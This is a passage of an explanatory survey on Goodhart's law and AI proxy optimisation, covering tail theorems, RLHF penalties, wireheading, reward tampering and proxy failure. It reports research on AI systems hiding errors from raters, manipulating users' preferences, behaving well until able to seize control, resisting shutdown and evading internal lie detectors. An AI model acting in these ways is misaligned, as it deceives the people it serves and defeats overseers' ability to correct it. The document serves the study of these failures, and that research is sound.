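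Stuart Armstrong makes a more general version of this point in *All I know is Goodhart*. Suppose an agent knows only that V may differ from U, and that any difference is as likely as its opposite. The possible differences cancel out in the agent's expected utility, so it should maximise U. To do anything else, it needs information about which way U is likely to be wrong.

Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had yet convincingly set out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse, but he offered one clue from Hibbard's smiling faces. Making people truly happy would produce more smiles than usual, though only a minute fraction of the number a machine could manufacture. Manufacturing as many smiles as possible would produce almost no happiness. In this example, the best outcome under the true objective V (happiness) scores reasonably well on the proxy U (smiles), but the best outcome under U scores terribly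 on V.

### Light and heavy tails

Later mathematical work has identified some of the conditions, and much depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential function. The normal distribution is light-tailed, so a value ten standard deviations above the mean practically never occurs. Under a heavy-tailed distribution in which the chance of exceeding *x* is 1/*x*³, a value above 10 occurs on average once in a thousand draws.

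An option could reach a U of 20 with a V and an X of 10 each, or with a V of 0 and an X of 20. If V and X are both standard normal, the even split is vastly more likely, because two large values are more likely together than one enormous one. If X has the heavy tail just described, the uneven split is vastly more likely. An X of 20 is then only modestly rarer than an X of 10, while a V of 10 is still almost impossible, so the high score is almost certainly due to error.

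Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved theorems about this. They model optimisation as choosing at random among the options whose U is above a threshold *t*, and ask what happens to the average V as *t* rises without limit. Both results below assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

- If X is heavy-tailed (strictly, subexponential, which is a slightly stronger condition) and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the average V of the chosen options returns to the average for all options.
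- If the tail of X falls faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average V of the chosen options grows without limit.

They call the first outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", which overstates the result. All the optimisation is wasted, but the outcome is no worse than a random choice. It can't be worse as long as V and X are independent, because an option with a higher V always has at least as good a chance of clearing the threshold. The options that clear it are therefore at least as good on average as the rest.

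El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than V, the correlation between U and V can become negative among the highest-scoring options. In that case, V rises at first and then falls as selection gets stricter. They suggest a rule of thumb under which, if the overall correlation is 0.99, selecting anything smaller than the top 14% of options may be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, a similar rule allows selecting roughly the top one in 50 billion.

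### A penalty for departing from ordinary behaviour

The developers of language models often try to limit the damage from errors in U by keeping the trained model close to the one they started with. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict which responses people will prefer, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The reward model's score is U. To keep the language model from straying into responses that the reward model judges badly, they subtract a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

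KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(*x*) log [P(*x*) / Q(*x*)].

Training aims to maximise E[U] − β·KL(P‖Q), where Q is the original model's distribution over responses and P is the new model's. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the original.

Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail completely if U is heavy-tailed under the original model. For any target average of U, however high, and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some model reaches the target within the limit. It can do so by very occasionally producing responses with enormous scores. Suppose the original model's chance of a response scoring above *x* is 1/*x*³. One response in a trillion then scores above 10,000. A new model that produces such responses one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 15, with a KL divergence from the original of only about 0.02. A higher threshold would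 give the same gain with an even smaller divergence. If the scores followed a standard normal distribution, raising the average by 15 would require a divergence of at least 112.5.

If V is light-tailed, a model with almost no KL divergence from the original must also have almost the same average V, so its arbitrarily high reward comes with no real improvement. This result doesn't require the error to be independent of V. If V and the error are instead both light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, the optimal model's average V grows without limit as developers relax the penalty.

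The failure result shows that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow during training, in which case V might improve. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The smaller model's scores for random text looked roughly normal, and so did the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model. The larger model's scores for 30,000 strings of random symbols were harder to interpret. A search for high-scoring strings found nothing like the rare, extremely high scores that the theorem needs. Using the best string in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by only 0.026 while producing a divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so it can't rule out heavy tails.

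Designers can rule out this particular failure by keeping the reward between a floor and a ceiling, but these limits can create another error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and once a gain or loss went past the limits, making it larger would not change the agent's reward.

### Errors that depend on the true value

Light tails are reassuring only if the errors are independent of V. Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent in practice, because earlier experiments found that language models got worse when researchers optimised them too hard against a reward model. Light-tailed, independent errors should not have that effect.

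They give an example of how the result can fail when the error depends on V. Let V be standard normal. When V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and otherwise there is no error. Every distribution here is light-tailed, and U is right on average for each value of V. But an option with a U of 8 is either one of the extremely rare options with a V of 8 or an ordinary option with a large error. The ordinary options are much more common, so a search for very high U ends up with options whose V is no more than 1. The errors also depended on V in Yudkowsky's ten-option example, where they were largest for the bad options and the search did worse than a random choice.

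Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied two kinds of dependence and defined four possible outcomes. The table describes each outcome as the threshold for U rises and gives a case where it occurs. The cases with independent errors come from the earlier papers.

| Outcome | What happens among the chosen options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | U stays correlated with V, and V approaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed V, light-tailed independent error |
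| Benign | The correlation falls to zero, but V still approaches its maximum | V and the error jointly normal, with V varying more than the error |
| Weak | V stays below some level short of its maximum | Light-tailed V, heavy-tailed independent error |
| Strong | V approaches its minimum | Exponentially distributed V, with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where V is small |

In the benign case the error may be correlated with V. Because V varies more than the error, U and V are still positively correlated to begin with, and V rises in proportion to the threshold. Yudkowsky's counterexample, in which V and the error vary equally, works the same way. The benign case also shows that a vanishing correlation between U and V can be a misleading warning sign. Among options that have all cleared a very high threshold, U is a poor guide to which is better, but all of them are very good.

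In the strong case, V falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, whereas with independent errors a heavier tail makes matters worse. This happens because of the particular way Majka and El-Mhamdi linked the error to V, so tail thickness alone is not a reliable measure of danger. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an even worse case, in which the error has the same mean and variance for every value of V but its extremes are most common where V is very negative. Maximising U then drives V towards minus infinity.

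Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use these results to argue for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. They say that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation, since better outcomes require narrow conditions, and that nobody can tell in advance at what point optimisation will start to do harm. The theorems support the claim about prediction, because the outcome depends on how errors behave at extremes nobody has observed and on how those errors relate to a V that nobody can write down. But the theorems don't show that the harmful combinations are common, and they apply in the limit of infinitely strict selection, whereas any real system chooses from a finite set of options.

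### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In every result above, optimisation means selecting from a fixed population of options. Garrabrant argued in 2017 that proxies also fail in other ways. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which MIRI announced that year, develops the argument and distinguishes four variants.

The normal example is a case of the regressional variant, in which selecting for U also selects for the noise in U. Height helps in basketball, but a coach who recruited the tallest people available would not get the best players.

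In the extremal variant, the relationship between U and V at extreme values differs from the one people observed at ordinary values. Height usually helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play. Garrabrant's earlier post gives a numerical example in which U is a whole number from 0 to 1,000 and V equals U, except that V is 0 when U is 1,000. The two are almost perfectly correlated, but the highest U has the lowest V.

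Causal failures occur when someone changes U by a route that doesn't affect V. If a teacher raises pupils' recorded grades, for example, the pupils haven't learned anything more. Garrabrant suggests testing for this variant by checking whether the problem disappears when people choose among existing cases with a high U instead of intervening to raise it. Choosing a pupil with good grades still works if nobody has altered the grades.

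The adversarial variant involves another agent with a different goal. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category, and that the regressional variant doesn't resemble what Goodhart's original law was about. The variants also differ in how avoidable they are. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the regressional effect is inevitable with any inexact measure, but in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim describes regressional and extremal failures as mistakes of over-optimisation that should be avoidable. Both can be true if designers can limit how hard a system optimises, which is the purpose of quantilisers.

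The tail results for independent errors cover the regressional variant. Garrabrant's description of it as by far the most benign of the four variants is right for light-tailed errors, but with heavy-tailed errors the benefit of optimising can vanish. The results for dependent errors cover part of the extremal variant, since they allow U to become a worse guide to V as U rises. They don't cover cases in which a hard limit on what is possible decides the outcome, as when U and V compete for the same resources.

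None of the theorems covers the causal or adversarial variants, in which someone's actions change the relationship between U and V. Garrabrant considers the adversarial variant the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law, and it also operated in New Zealand's emergency departments. Before the target existed, a recorded stay of exactly six hours had no special significance. The target gave staff a reason to record that figure, which changed what it meant, and no study of the errors in earlier records could have measured that change in advance.

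## Changing the measurement instead of the world

Staff at the New Zealand hospitals could improve their figures by treating patients faster or by changing what they recorded. A machine has a similar option whenever its objective depends on a signal it can tamper with. If U is high when a camera shows food, the machine can raise U by bringing food into the room or by holding a picture of food in front of the camera.

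The extreme form of this is wireheading, a term that comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) classes wireheading as a subset of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a reward while failing at what the designers wanted. In most reward hacking, the reward works as designed but measures the wrong thing, whereas in wireheading the agent interferes with the measurement. Hibbard's machine would be hacking its reward in the ordinary way if it built smiling dolls, but wireheading if it fed a recording of smiles into its own recogniser.

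### Agents that maximise a reward signal

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an idealised agent called AIXI. At each turn it receives an observation, part of which is a reward, and chooses an action. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives simpler ones more weight, and drops those that its observations contradict. It considers every sequence of actions up to a fixed length and takes the first step of the one with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it describes exactly how a perfect reward maximiser would behave.

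In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter used the same set-up to define a score for intelligence. An agent A scores

LH(A) = Σ 2^(−length of *M*) · R(*M*, A),

where the sum covers computable environments *M*, the length is the number of bits in the shortest program for *M*, and R(*M*, A) is the total reward that A observes in *M*.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a score of this general type, but objected that this one depends only on what the agent observes. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) gives the example of an agent rewarded whenever its video input contains smiling human faces. An agent with a high score would very likely put a photograph of smiling people in front of the camera and keep it there.

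People could penalise the agent whenever they caught it tampering, but Soares expects that a capable agent would then keep them happy while it looked for a way to take permanent control of the reward. Better sensors would make tampering harder, but the agent would still choose the easiest way to produce the signal. U therefore tracks V only if achieving the intended result is the easiest way to get the reward, which Soares thinks is almost impossible to guarantee. According to Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hutter had already discussed in 2005 whether an AI that gets its reward from humans might manipulate or threaten them to get more.

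*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends the argument. An agent that maximises the sum of all future rewards gains most from tampering if nobody ever stops it, so it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. It also has a reason to behave well until it has a workable plan for taking control. The argument applies to agents that maximise future reward, but training a system with rewards may not produce one.

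### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of ideal agent would deceive themselves if they could. They gave variants of AIXI access to a "delusion box", a device that replaces the agent's observations with whatever the agent programs it to show.

For a reward maximiser, let *p* be the probability that it assigns to having such a box, and let *r* be the average reward it expects if it has a box but leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least *p*, because a working box can always show the maximum reward of 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if the agent would get a perfect reward in a world without a box. The first figure is larger when

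*p* > 1/(2 − *r*).

An agent that expects to earn 0.5 honestly will therefore use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

Giving the agent a goal instead of a reward doesn't help if the goal is still a condition on its observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent values success half as much for each step of delay. If using the delusion box to fake the right observations takes ten fewer steps than achieving the goal, the agent will use the box even if it thinks the box has only about a one in a thousand chance of working. The box saves more steps on harder tasks, so the agent has a stronger incentive to use it.

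An agent that tries to predict its observations also uses the box, to make them easy to predict. Of the four agents that Ring and Orseau studied, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on the box, because watching its own program's output tells it little about the rest of the world. But seeking knowledge is a poor substitute for concern about human welfare, because an agent could still harm people while gathering accurate observations.

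### The sandwich example

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes defining utility on the agent's learned model of the world instead of on its observations. Taylor and colleagues call this kind of goal an environmental goal and use the example of lunch to show why it is hard to specify.

Suppose designers want a system to put food in a room. They could place various objects on a scale in front of a camera and label the readings, or ask a person in the room to press a button whenever there is food. The resulting data would fit the goal "there is food in the room" and the goal "the camera, the scale and the person all respond as if there were food in the room" equally well.

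Taylor and colleagues assume that the system has learned a model in which the world can be in many different states *S*. The designers put a sandwich in the room and note which state the model is in. They call this state *G*. A function φ then summarises each state as a short list of numbers, its features, and the system's utility is

U(*S*) = −‖φ(*S*) − φ(*G*)‖².

The score is minus the squared distance between the features of *S* and those of *G*, so the best possible score is 0. Whether the system makes real sandwiches depends on the features φ assigns to three states.

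| State | What the system has done | Readings now | Readings after further actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Put a sandwich in the room | Food | Still food when the camera moves |
| B | Put a printed picture in front of the camera and a rock on the scale, and tricked the person into pressing the button | Food | Moving the camera reveals the paper |
| C | Unplugged the camera and scale, and plugged in a simulation of A | Food | The same as in A, whatever the system does |

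One way to choose φ is to look for features that help predict future observations. A and B produce the same readings now but different readings once the camera moves, so φ has to give them different features. U can then rank the real sandwich above the picture. This method fails for C because the simulation responds to every action exactly as the real room would. Giving A and C the same features therefore causes no wrong predictions, and more data or a better model won't separate them.

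Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a system is unlikely to build a simulated world to avoid a task as easy as making a sandwich. They expect simulation to become more likely when the real task is very difficult, which agrees with Ring and Orseau's result for the goal-seeking agent.

The suggested remedy is to require features that change slowly. Just before the system enters the simulation, it can still back out and see that the room is empty, so the features of that earlier state must be far from those of A. C therefore can't have the same features as A, because they would have to jump as the system entered the simulation. Suppose the earlier state is 10 units from A and features can move at most 1 unit per step. C must then be at least 9 units from A, and if A matches *G* exactly, U(C) is at most −81 while U(A) is 0.

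Even with a speed limit, the features could have drifted all the way to those of A after ten steps inside the simulation. Bringing a real sandwich into an empty room also changes the features, so if the limit is too strict, φ will be slow to register success. Taylor and colleagues thought the idea worth exploring but said it still needed formal work and experiments.

An environmental goal also has to keep its meaning when the system's model of the world changes. Soares gives the example of a system told to make diamond, which its designers define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the system replaces its atomic model with one made of protons, neutrons and electrons, it may find no "carbon atoms" in the new model and rate every likely outcome the same. He uses the term "ontology identification" for the task of working out which parts of a new model a goal refers to. This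 task should be even harder for welfare, which has no exact definition.

### People as the measuring instrument

In state B the system fools a person as well as a camera. It can also fool a person when U is that person's own report of their satisfaction. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares imagines an operator whose friend needs to go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that the friend is safe, and use the resources it saved to improve the operator's life. An operator who trusts the report may prefer the second outcome, although most people who knew the facts would not. The operator would sincerely report high satisfaction, and a wellbeing survey would record the deception as an improvement.

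Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the mathematics of this problem for RLHF. They assume that a person sees only part of what happened, forms beliefs about the rest, and judges the result by its expected value. If what the person sees depends only on what happened, with no random noise, training on enough of these judgements favours whatever maximises

U(*s*) = Σ P(*s′* | what the person sees of *s*) · V(*s′*),

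where *s* is what happened, *s′* is something the person thinks may have happened, and P is the person's belief.

In their example, an assistant tries to install software and can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and an untouched computer is worth 0. If the person sees the error, they rate the result −5. If the assistant hides it, the person might think there is an 80% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 20% chance that the installation failed, and so rate the result −1. Hiding the error raises the rating U by 4 and leaves the actual value V unchanged.

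Lang and colleagues proved that if maximising U produces less V than was possible, the system must be making people overestimate its results by more than they would have overestimated the best system's, sacrificing some value to make a better impression, or both. The gap disappears if people know exactly how the system behaves and reason perfectly about the consequences, but then they hardly need to observe anything. A more practical remedy is to interpret people's ratings using a model of what they believe. This is sometimes enough to recover V, but in other cases very different versions of V fit the same ratings.

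Even a fully informed person's preferences may be an unreliable measure, because a system can change them. Soares points out that a system built to satisfy its operator's preferences may rate an action highly because the action makes those preferences easier to satisfy. Designers can't simply forbid the system to influence the operator, since even asking a question has some influence.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. If the assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, it may do better by soothing her worries than by encouraging her to change her diet. Alice ends up eating badly. She accurately reports that she is satisfied, but she is judging by a standard that the assistant gave her.

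In another of their examples, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100. Over ten steps the ratings add up to +800, so a system that maximises them will convert him. Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this, but if he started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him that way.

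Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either encouraged influence that people might not want or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice. They also found that the same mathematics can describe a different situation in which the influence seems welcome. A rise in reported satisfaction therefore isn't enough to tell whether people have learned something or been manipulated.

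*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) proves that when an agent influences which objective it learns, it can get a higher score while doing worse by every standard a person might adopt. Suppose Alice gets 3 units of health and 9 of pleasure if the system leaves her preferences alone, but only 2 and 8 if it soothes her. If she ends up caring only about health in the first case and only about pleasure in the second, a system scored by her final preferences gets 3 for leaving her preferences alone and 8 for soothing her.

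One response is to ask what people would want after careful reflection. Soares warns that a system might then search for moral arguments that people approve of once they have heard them. Among ordinary arguments, the ones that persuade intelligent sceptics are often valid. But a powerful search for the most persuasive argument could find one that causes a religious conversion or a psychotic breakdown. This is another case of Goodhart's curse, with persuasiveness as U and validity as V. Asking the operator to check the argument may not help, because a sufficiently persuasive invalid argument will also convince the operator that it is valid. Satisfaction that persists after reflection is therefore better evidence of welfare only if nobody has optimised the arguments people reflect on.

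### Treating reward as evidence

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposed agents that treat their observations as evidence about an unknown utility function and try to maximise that function. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) applied the idea to rewards. In its model, a person observes the state of the world and gives a reward equal to that state's true value, V. The reward reaches the agent through a sensor that the agent may have altered. The agent has a prior over candidates for V and updates it using the reward.

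This change alone does not alter the agent's behaviour. If the agent receives a reward of 1, for example, it keeps only the candidates that value the current state at 1. The value it expects therefore equals the reward it expects, so it chooses the same actions as an ordinary reward maximiser.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess-playing agent that assigns a probability of 2/3 to the correct hypothesis, that losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth +1. Not losing is worth 0 under both. The agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report +1. The false report rules out the correct hypothesis, so the agent calculates that losing this way is worth +1.

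Everitt and Hutter's solution is to allow the agent only actions after which the rewards it predicts match the rewards its beliefs about V imply. The chess player's beliefs imply a 1/3 chance of a +1 reward after a loss, but altering the sensor makes that reward certain, so the rule excludes that action. They proved that under this rule the agent ranks actions by its existing beliefs about V. Losing is then worth (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(+1) = −1/3, so the agent tries not to lose. It can still learn from the rewards it receives, but it gains nothing by manipulating them. Designers don't have to list the actions that count as tampering.

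Everitt and Hutter tested the rule in a toy world with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions. The ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state where its sensor was stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the agent constrained by the rule could choose only states where its sensor worked properly.

The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. Taylor and colleagues note that the method still needs someone to supply a representation of the world's states and a reasonable prior over utility functions. The prior must agree with the agent's predictions about reward wherever the sensor is working, so designers need at least a few situations where they are sure the sensor works. The method also assumes that people see the true state and reward it correctly unless the agent interferes. The person installing software doesn't see the true state, and Alice has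 no fixed V for the agent to learn.

In a related approach, an agent judges possible futures by its current reward function. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises results by Everitt and others showing that such an agent has no incentive to rewrite that function. But *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) notes that Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with a reward function from tampering with its input. If the current function rewards images of food, the agent has no reason to change the function, but it can still earn the reward by holding up a picture of food.

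### Work in 2025 and 2026

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) continues the theory of ideal agents by extending AIXI to a wider class of utility functions. These functions still rate histories of actions and observations, and a real sandwich and a perfect simulation of one can produce identical histories. *Satisfied, Not Solving* examines wireheading when the reward has an upper bound and the agent can raise its reward without helping with the task. The bound limits how much the agent can gain by tampering, but a fake signal can reach it as easily as a real one.

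Other researchers try to use information the system already has. A system that has plugged itself into a simulation may well represent that fact in its model, even if its sensors show a sandwich. The research report *Eliciting latent knowledge* examines how to train a system to reveal such facts and treats ontology identification as a crucial part of the problem. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it to act as it would for an ideal evaluator. The training includes no ideal evaluator, so success depends on how the model extrapolates from the imperfect ones.

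Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that simple classifiers can often use this activity to distinguish true statements from false ones, even when the model's output is false. The paper's own method compares the model's internal responses to the correct answer and to wrong alternatives, so it can be used without knowing in advance which answer is correct. But such a detector is also a sensor, and optimisation can defeat it. The paper cites 2026 experiments in which researchers optimised a model's internal activity to evade detectors, which then caught none of the harmful behaviour even though it continued.

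## What has been proved about optimising a fixed proxy

Hibbard's smiling faces show that maximising a proxy can go badly wrong, but an example can't show when this must happen. Researchers outside MIRI have since proved theorems on that question, each for a simplified world with a true value V and a proxy U that designers choose once and never change.

### Proxies that leave out an attribute

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world by a list of attributes that people care about. Human welfare, V, rises with every attribute, while the proxy, U, rises with some and ignores at least one. A cost function C also rises with every attribute and can't exceed a fixed limit, so the attributes compete for shared resources. Each attribute also has a floor. The system moves the world from one possible state to the next until U is as high as possible, and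 people have no control over the route.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that U leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that U includes, and raise U further, so U could not have been at its maximum.

The paper's example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. V is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. U is the sum of only revenue and engagement, because they are easier to measure than wellbeing. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the service starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement and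 6 units each of diversity and wellbeing. The table shows one way the attributes could change as U rises.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and wellbeing (each) | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

V rises at first because the service has unused capacity and earns little revenue. It peaks when all four attributes are equal and ends below its starting value. In the paper's own simulation, optimisation eventually lowered V below its starting value whichever two attributes U contained.

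The main theorem shows that the loss has no limit under a condition called compactness, which requires that, for any level *v*, the feasible states with a V of at least *v* form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually reach a state that is either impossible or bad. Compactness holds if and only if, for every proxy U that omits an attribute and every level *v*, however low, maximising U eventually takes V down to *v* or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

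The proof starts from the feasible states where V is at least *v*. By compactness, one of these states has the highest U. From there, the system can lower the omitted attribute a little more and use the freed resources to increase something that U counts, which raises U further. Any state with U that high must have V below *v*, and the system will end up among such states.

Compactness holds, for example, if V and C are both sums with a separate term for each attribute, every extra unit of an attribute has some minimum cost, and the value of an extra unit relative to its cost shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

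### When the loss is real

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition, using an example with two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. V is *x* + *y*, both attributes have a floor of zero, and the limit on resources is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A system that maximises U = *x* ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at 0, so V is about 4.25. That is a loss if the world started at *x* = *y* = 3, where V was 6, but a small gain if it started at *x* = *y* = 2, where V was 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why only one is harmful. The loss grows without limit only if the floor keeps dropping. With a floor of −10 for beauty, for example, V would end at about −5.7.

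Compactness also excludes every V that has a lowest possible value, so the theorem can't be used by anyone who thinks there is a limit to how bad human welfare can get. Neth rescales V to between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve, which leaves the ranking of states unchanged. The system still ends in the same state and people are just as disappointed with it, but compactness now fails.

Neth proposes two other conditions:

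- **Minimal Balance.** In every possible state where V is highest, at least one ignored attribute is above its floor. Maximising U then misses the best outcome.
- **Actual Balance.** Some ignored attribute is above its floor at the start, and every possible state in which it is at its floor is worse than the start. Maximising U then leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

Both conclusions follow almost immediately from the result about floors. Actual Balance fails when the world starts at *x* = *y* = 2, but it holds when the world starts at *x* = *y* = 3, because no possible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25.

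Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. A recommendation service with no diversity and 5.8 units of each of the other attributes would have a value V of 17.3, more than the 16 it started with. The same is true if it has no wellbeing instead of no diversity, so Actual Balance fails. V still falls to 14.1, because the system gives up both diversity and wellbeing.

Actual Balance also comes close to assuming the conclusion, but people can often judge whether it holds without being able to write V down. Neth considers a university department that maximises its number of publications. If the department's present output is better than any number of papers with no significance, maximising the count will eventually damage its research. Neth acknowledges that the proofs don't show how soon this would happen, because they don't show how quickly the system reaches its final state.

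### Replacing the proxy as the world changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is to keep updating U. This requires some restriction on the system, because one that can waste resources might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. If people have to plan for that, their safest choice is to switch the system off immediately. The paper therefore assumes an efficient system, which puts everything it takes from the attributes U omits into those U includes.

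Designers then need to know each attribute's sensitivity, which is the value of a little more of it divided by the cost:

sensitivity of attribute *i* = (∂V/∂*sᵢ*) / (∂C/∂*sᵢ*),

where *sᵢ* is the amount of the attribute. If U contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any efficient increase in U that stays close to the current state also increases V. The system is moving resources from places where they do less good to places where they do more. As it moves further, the sensitivities change, so the designers must choose a new U before the old one starts to do harm.

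In the recommendation example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its amount. Sensitivity starts at 0.25 for revenue and engagement and 0.08 for diversity and wellbeing, so the designers' U is the right one to start with. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a stronger guarantee for a system that can also hold every attribute outside U constant. If the designers regularly reset U to cover the most and the least sensitive attributes, V converges to its maximum. The proof requires V to have diminishing returns and C to have rising costs.

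Neth points out that this method requires designers to measure every attribute and its effect on V, and if they could do that they would hardly need a proxy. Neth suggests a less demanding method, which is to stop when V starts to fall and then try a different proxy. People would only have to know whether V was rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell, because harm may show up late or have some other cause. Both methods also need a system that doesn't resist the change and that alters the world slowly enough for people to keep up.

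### Proxies that are almost right

Omitting an attribute is a large error, and designers might hope that a proxy close enough to V would be safe. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines three ways in which a proxy U could be close to V. In each, training guarantees that U resembles V in some respect, and a system then optimises the world for U with ever greater power.

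They define an optimiser broadly. It starts with a probability for each state of the world and shifts probability towards states with high U. With unlimited power, it puts almost all the probability on states where U is close to its maximum. One example, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies each state's probability by *e*^(*k*U), where *k* is its power, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Cross and colleagues call U catastrophic if every possible optimiser would drive the average V down to its lowest possible value.

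In the finite version, the world has a limited number of states, V and U lie between 0 and 1, and training guarantees that U is exactly right for all but a fraction β of the states. The example is a system that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach.

| Setting of the switches | V | U |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
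| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy U is right about three of the four states, but any sufficiently powerful optimiser of U will crash the trains. The same construction works for any V that varies between states and never reaches 1. The proxy copies V everywhere except at the worst state, which it rates 1. To rule out a catastrophic proxy, training must therefore get every state right, and with 20 switches there are more than a million states.

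The requirement is less strict if some states are perfect. If V takes at least three values, a catastrophic proxy exists only if β allows errors about all the perfect states and at least one other state. This result offers limited reassurance, because a proxy counts as catastrophic only if every optimiser does harm. If U correctly gave 1 to a perfect state but also gave 1 to a crash, some optimisers would choose the perfect state and others the crash, so U would not count as catastrophic.

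In the continuous version, a state is a point in a space with *n* dimensions, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. V and U vary smoothly enough to have no sudden jumps, and each reaches both 0 and 1 somewhere. Training guarantees that if someone samples a state at random, the chance that U and V differ by more than α is less than β. Cross and colleagues proved that a catastrophic proxy exists for every such V and for every α and β between 0 and 1, however small. The proof takes V, trims its highest values slightly, and adds a narrow spike at the worst state that rises to 1. The spike can be narrow enough for the tests to miss it, but a powerful optimiser will find it because it contains the highest U in the world. (The construction adds a second spike, down to 0, so that U covers the full range.)

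Cross and colleagues admit that the spike is not a natural function, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with humanity. But in a world with many dimensions, a spike doesn't have to be very narrow for random tests to miss it. With 20 dimensions, a region one-tenth as wide as the world in every direction takes up 10⁻²⁰ of the world's volume.

A limit on how far U and V can differ in any state would rule out catastrophe. If they never differed by more than *d*, the state with the highest U would have a V within 2*d* of the best possible. Random tests can't establish such a limit because they leave nearly all states unexamined.

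### Wrong trade-offs between the right attributes

The third version again uses attributes, but U now rises with every attribute that V rises with. U and V can still differ in how much of one attribute makes up for a loss of another.

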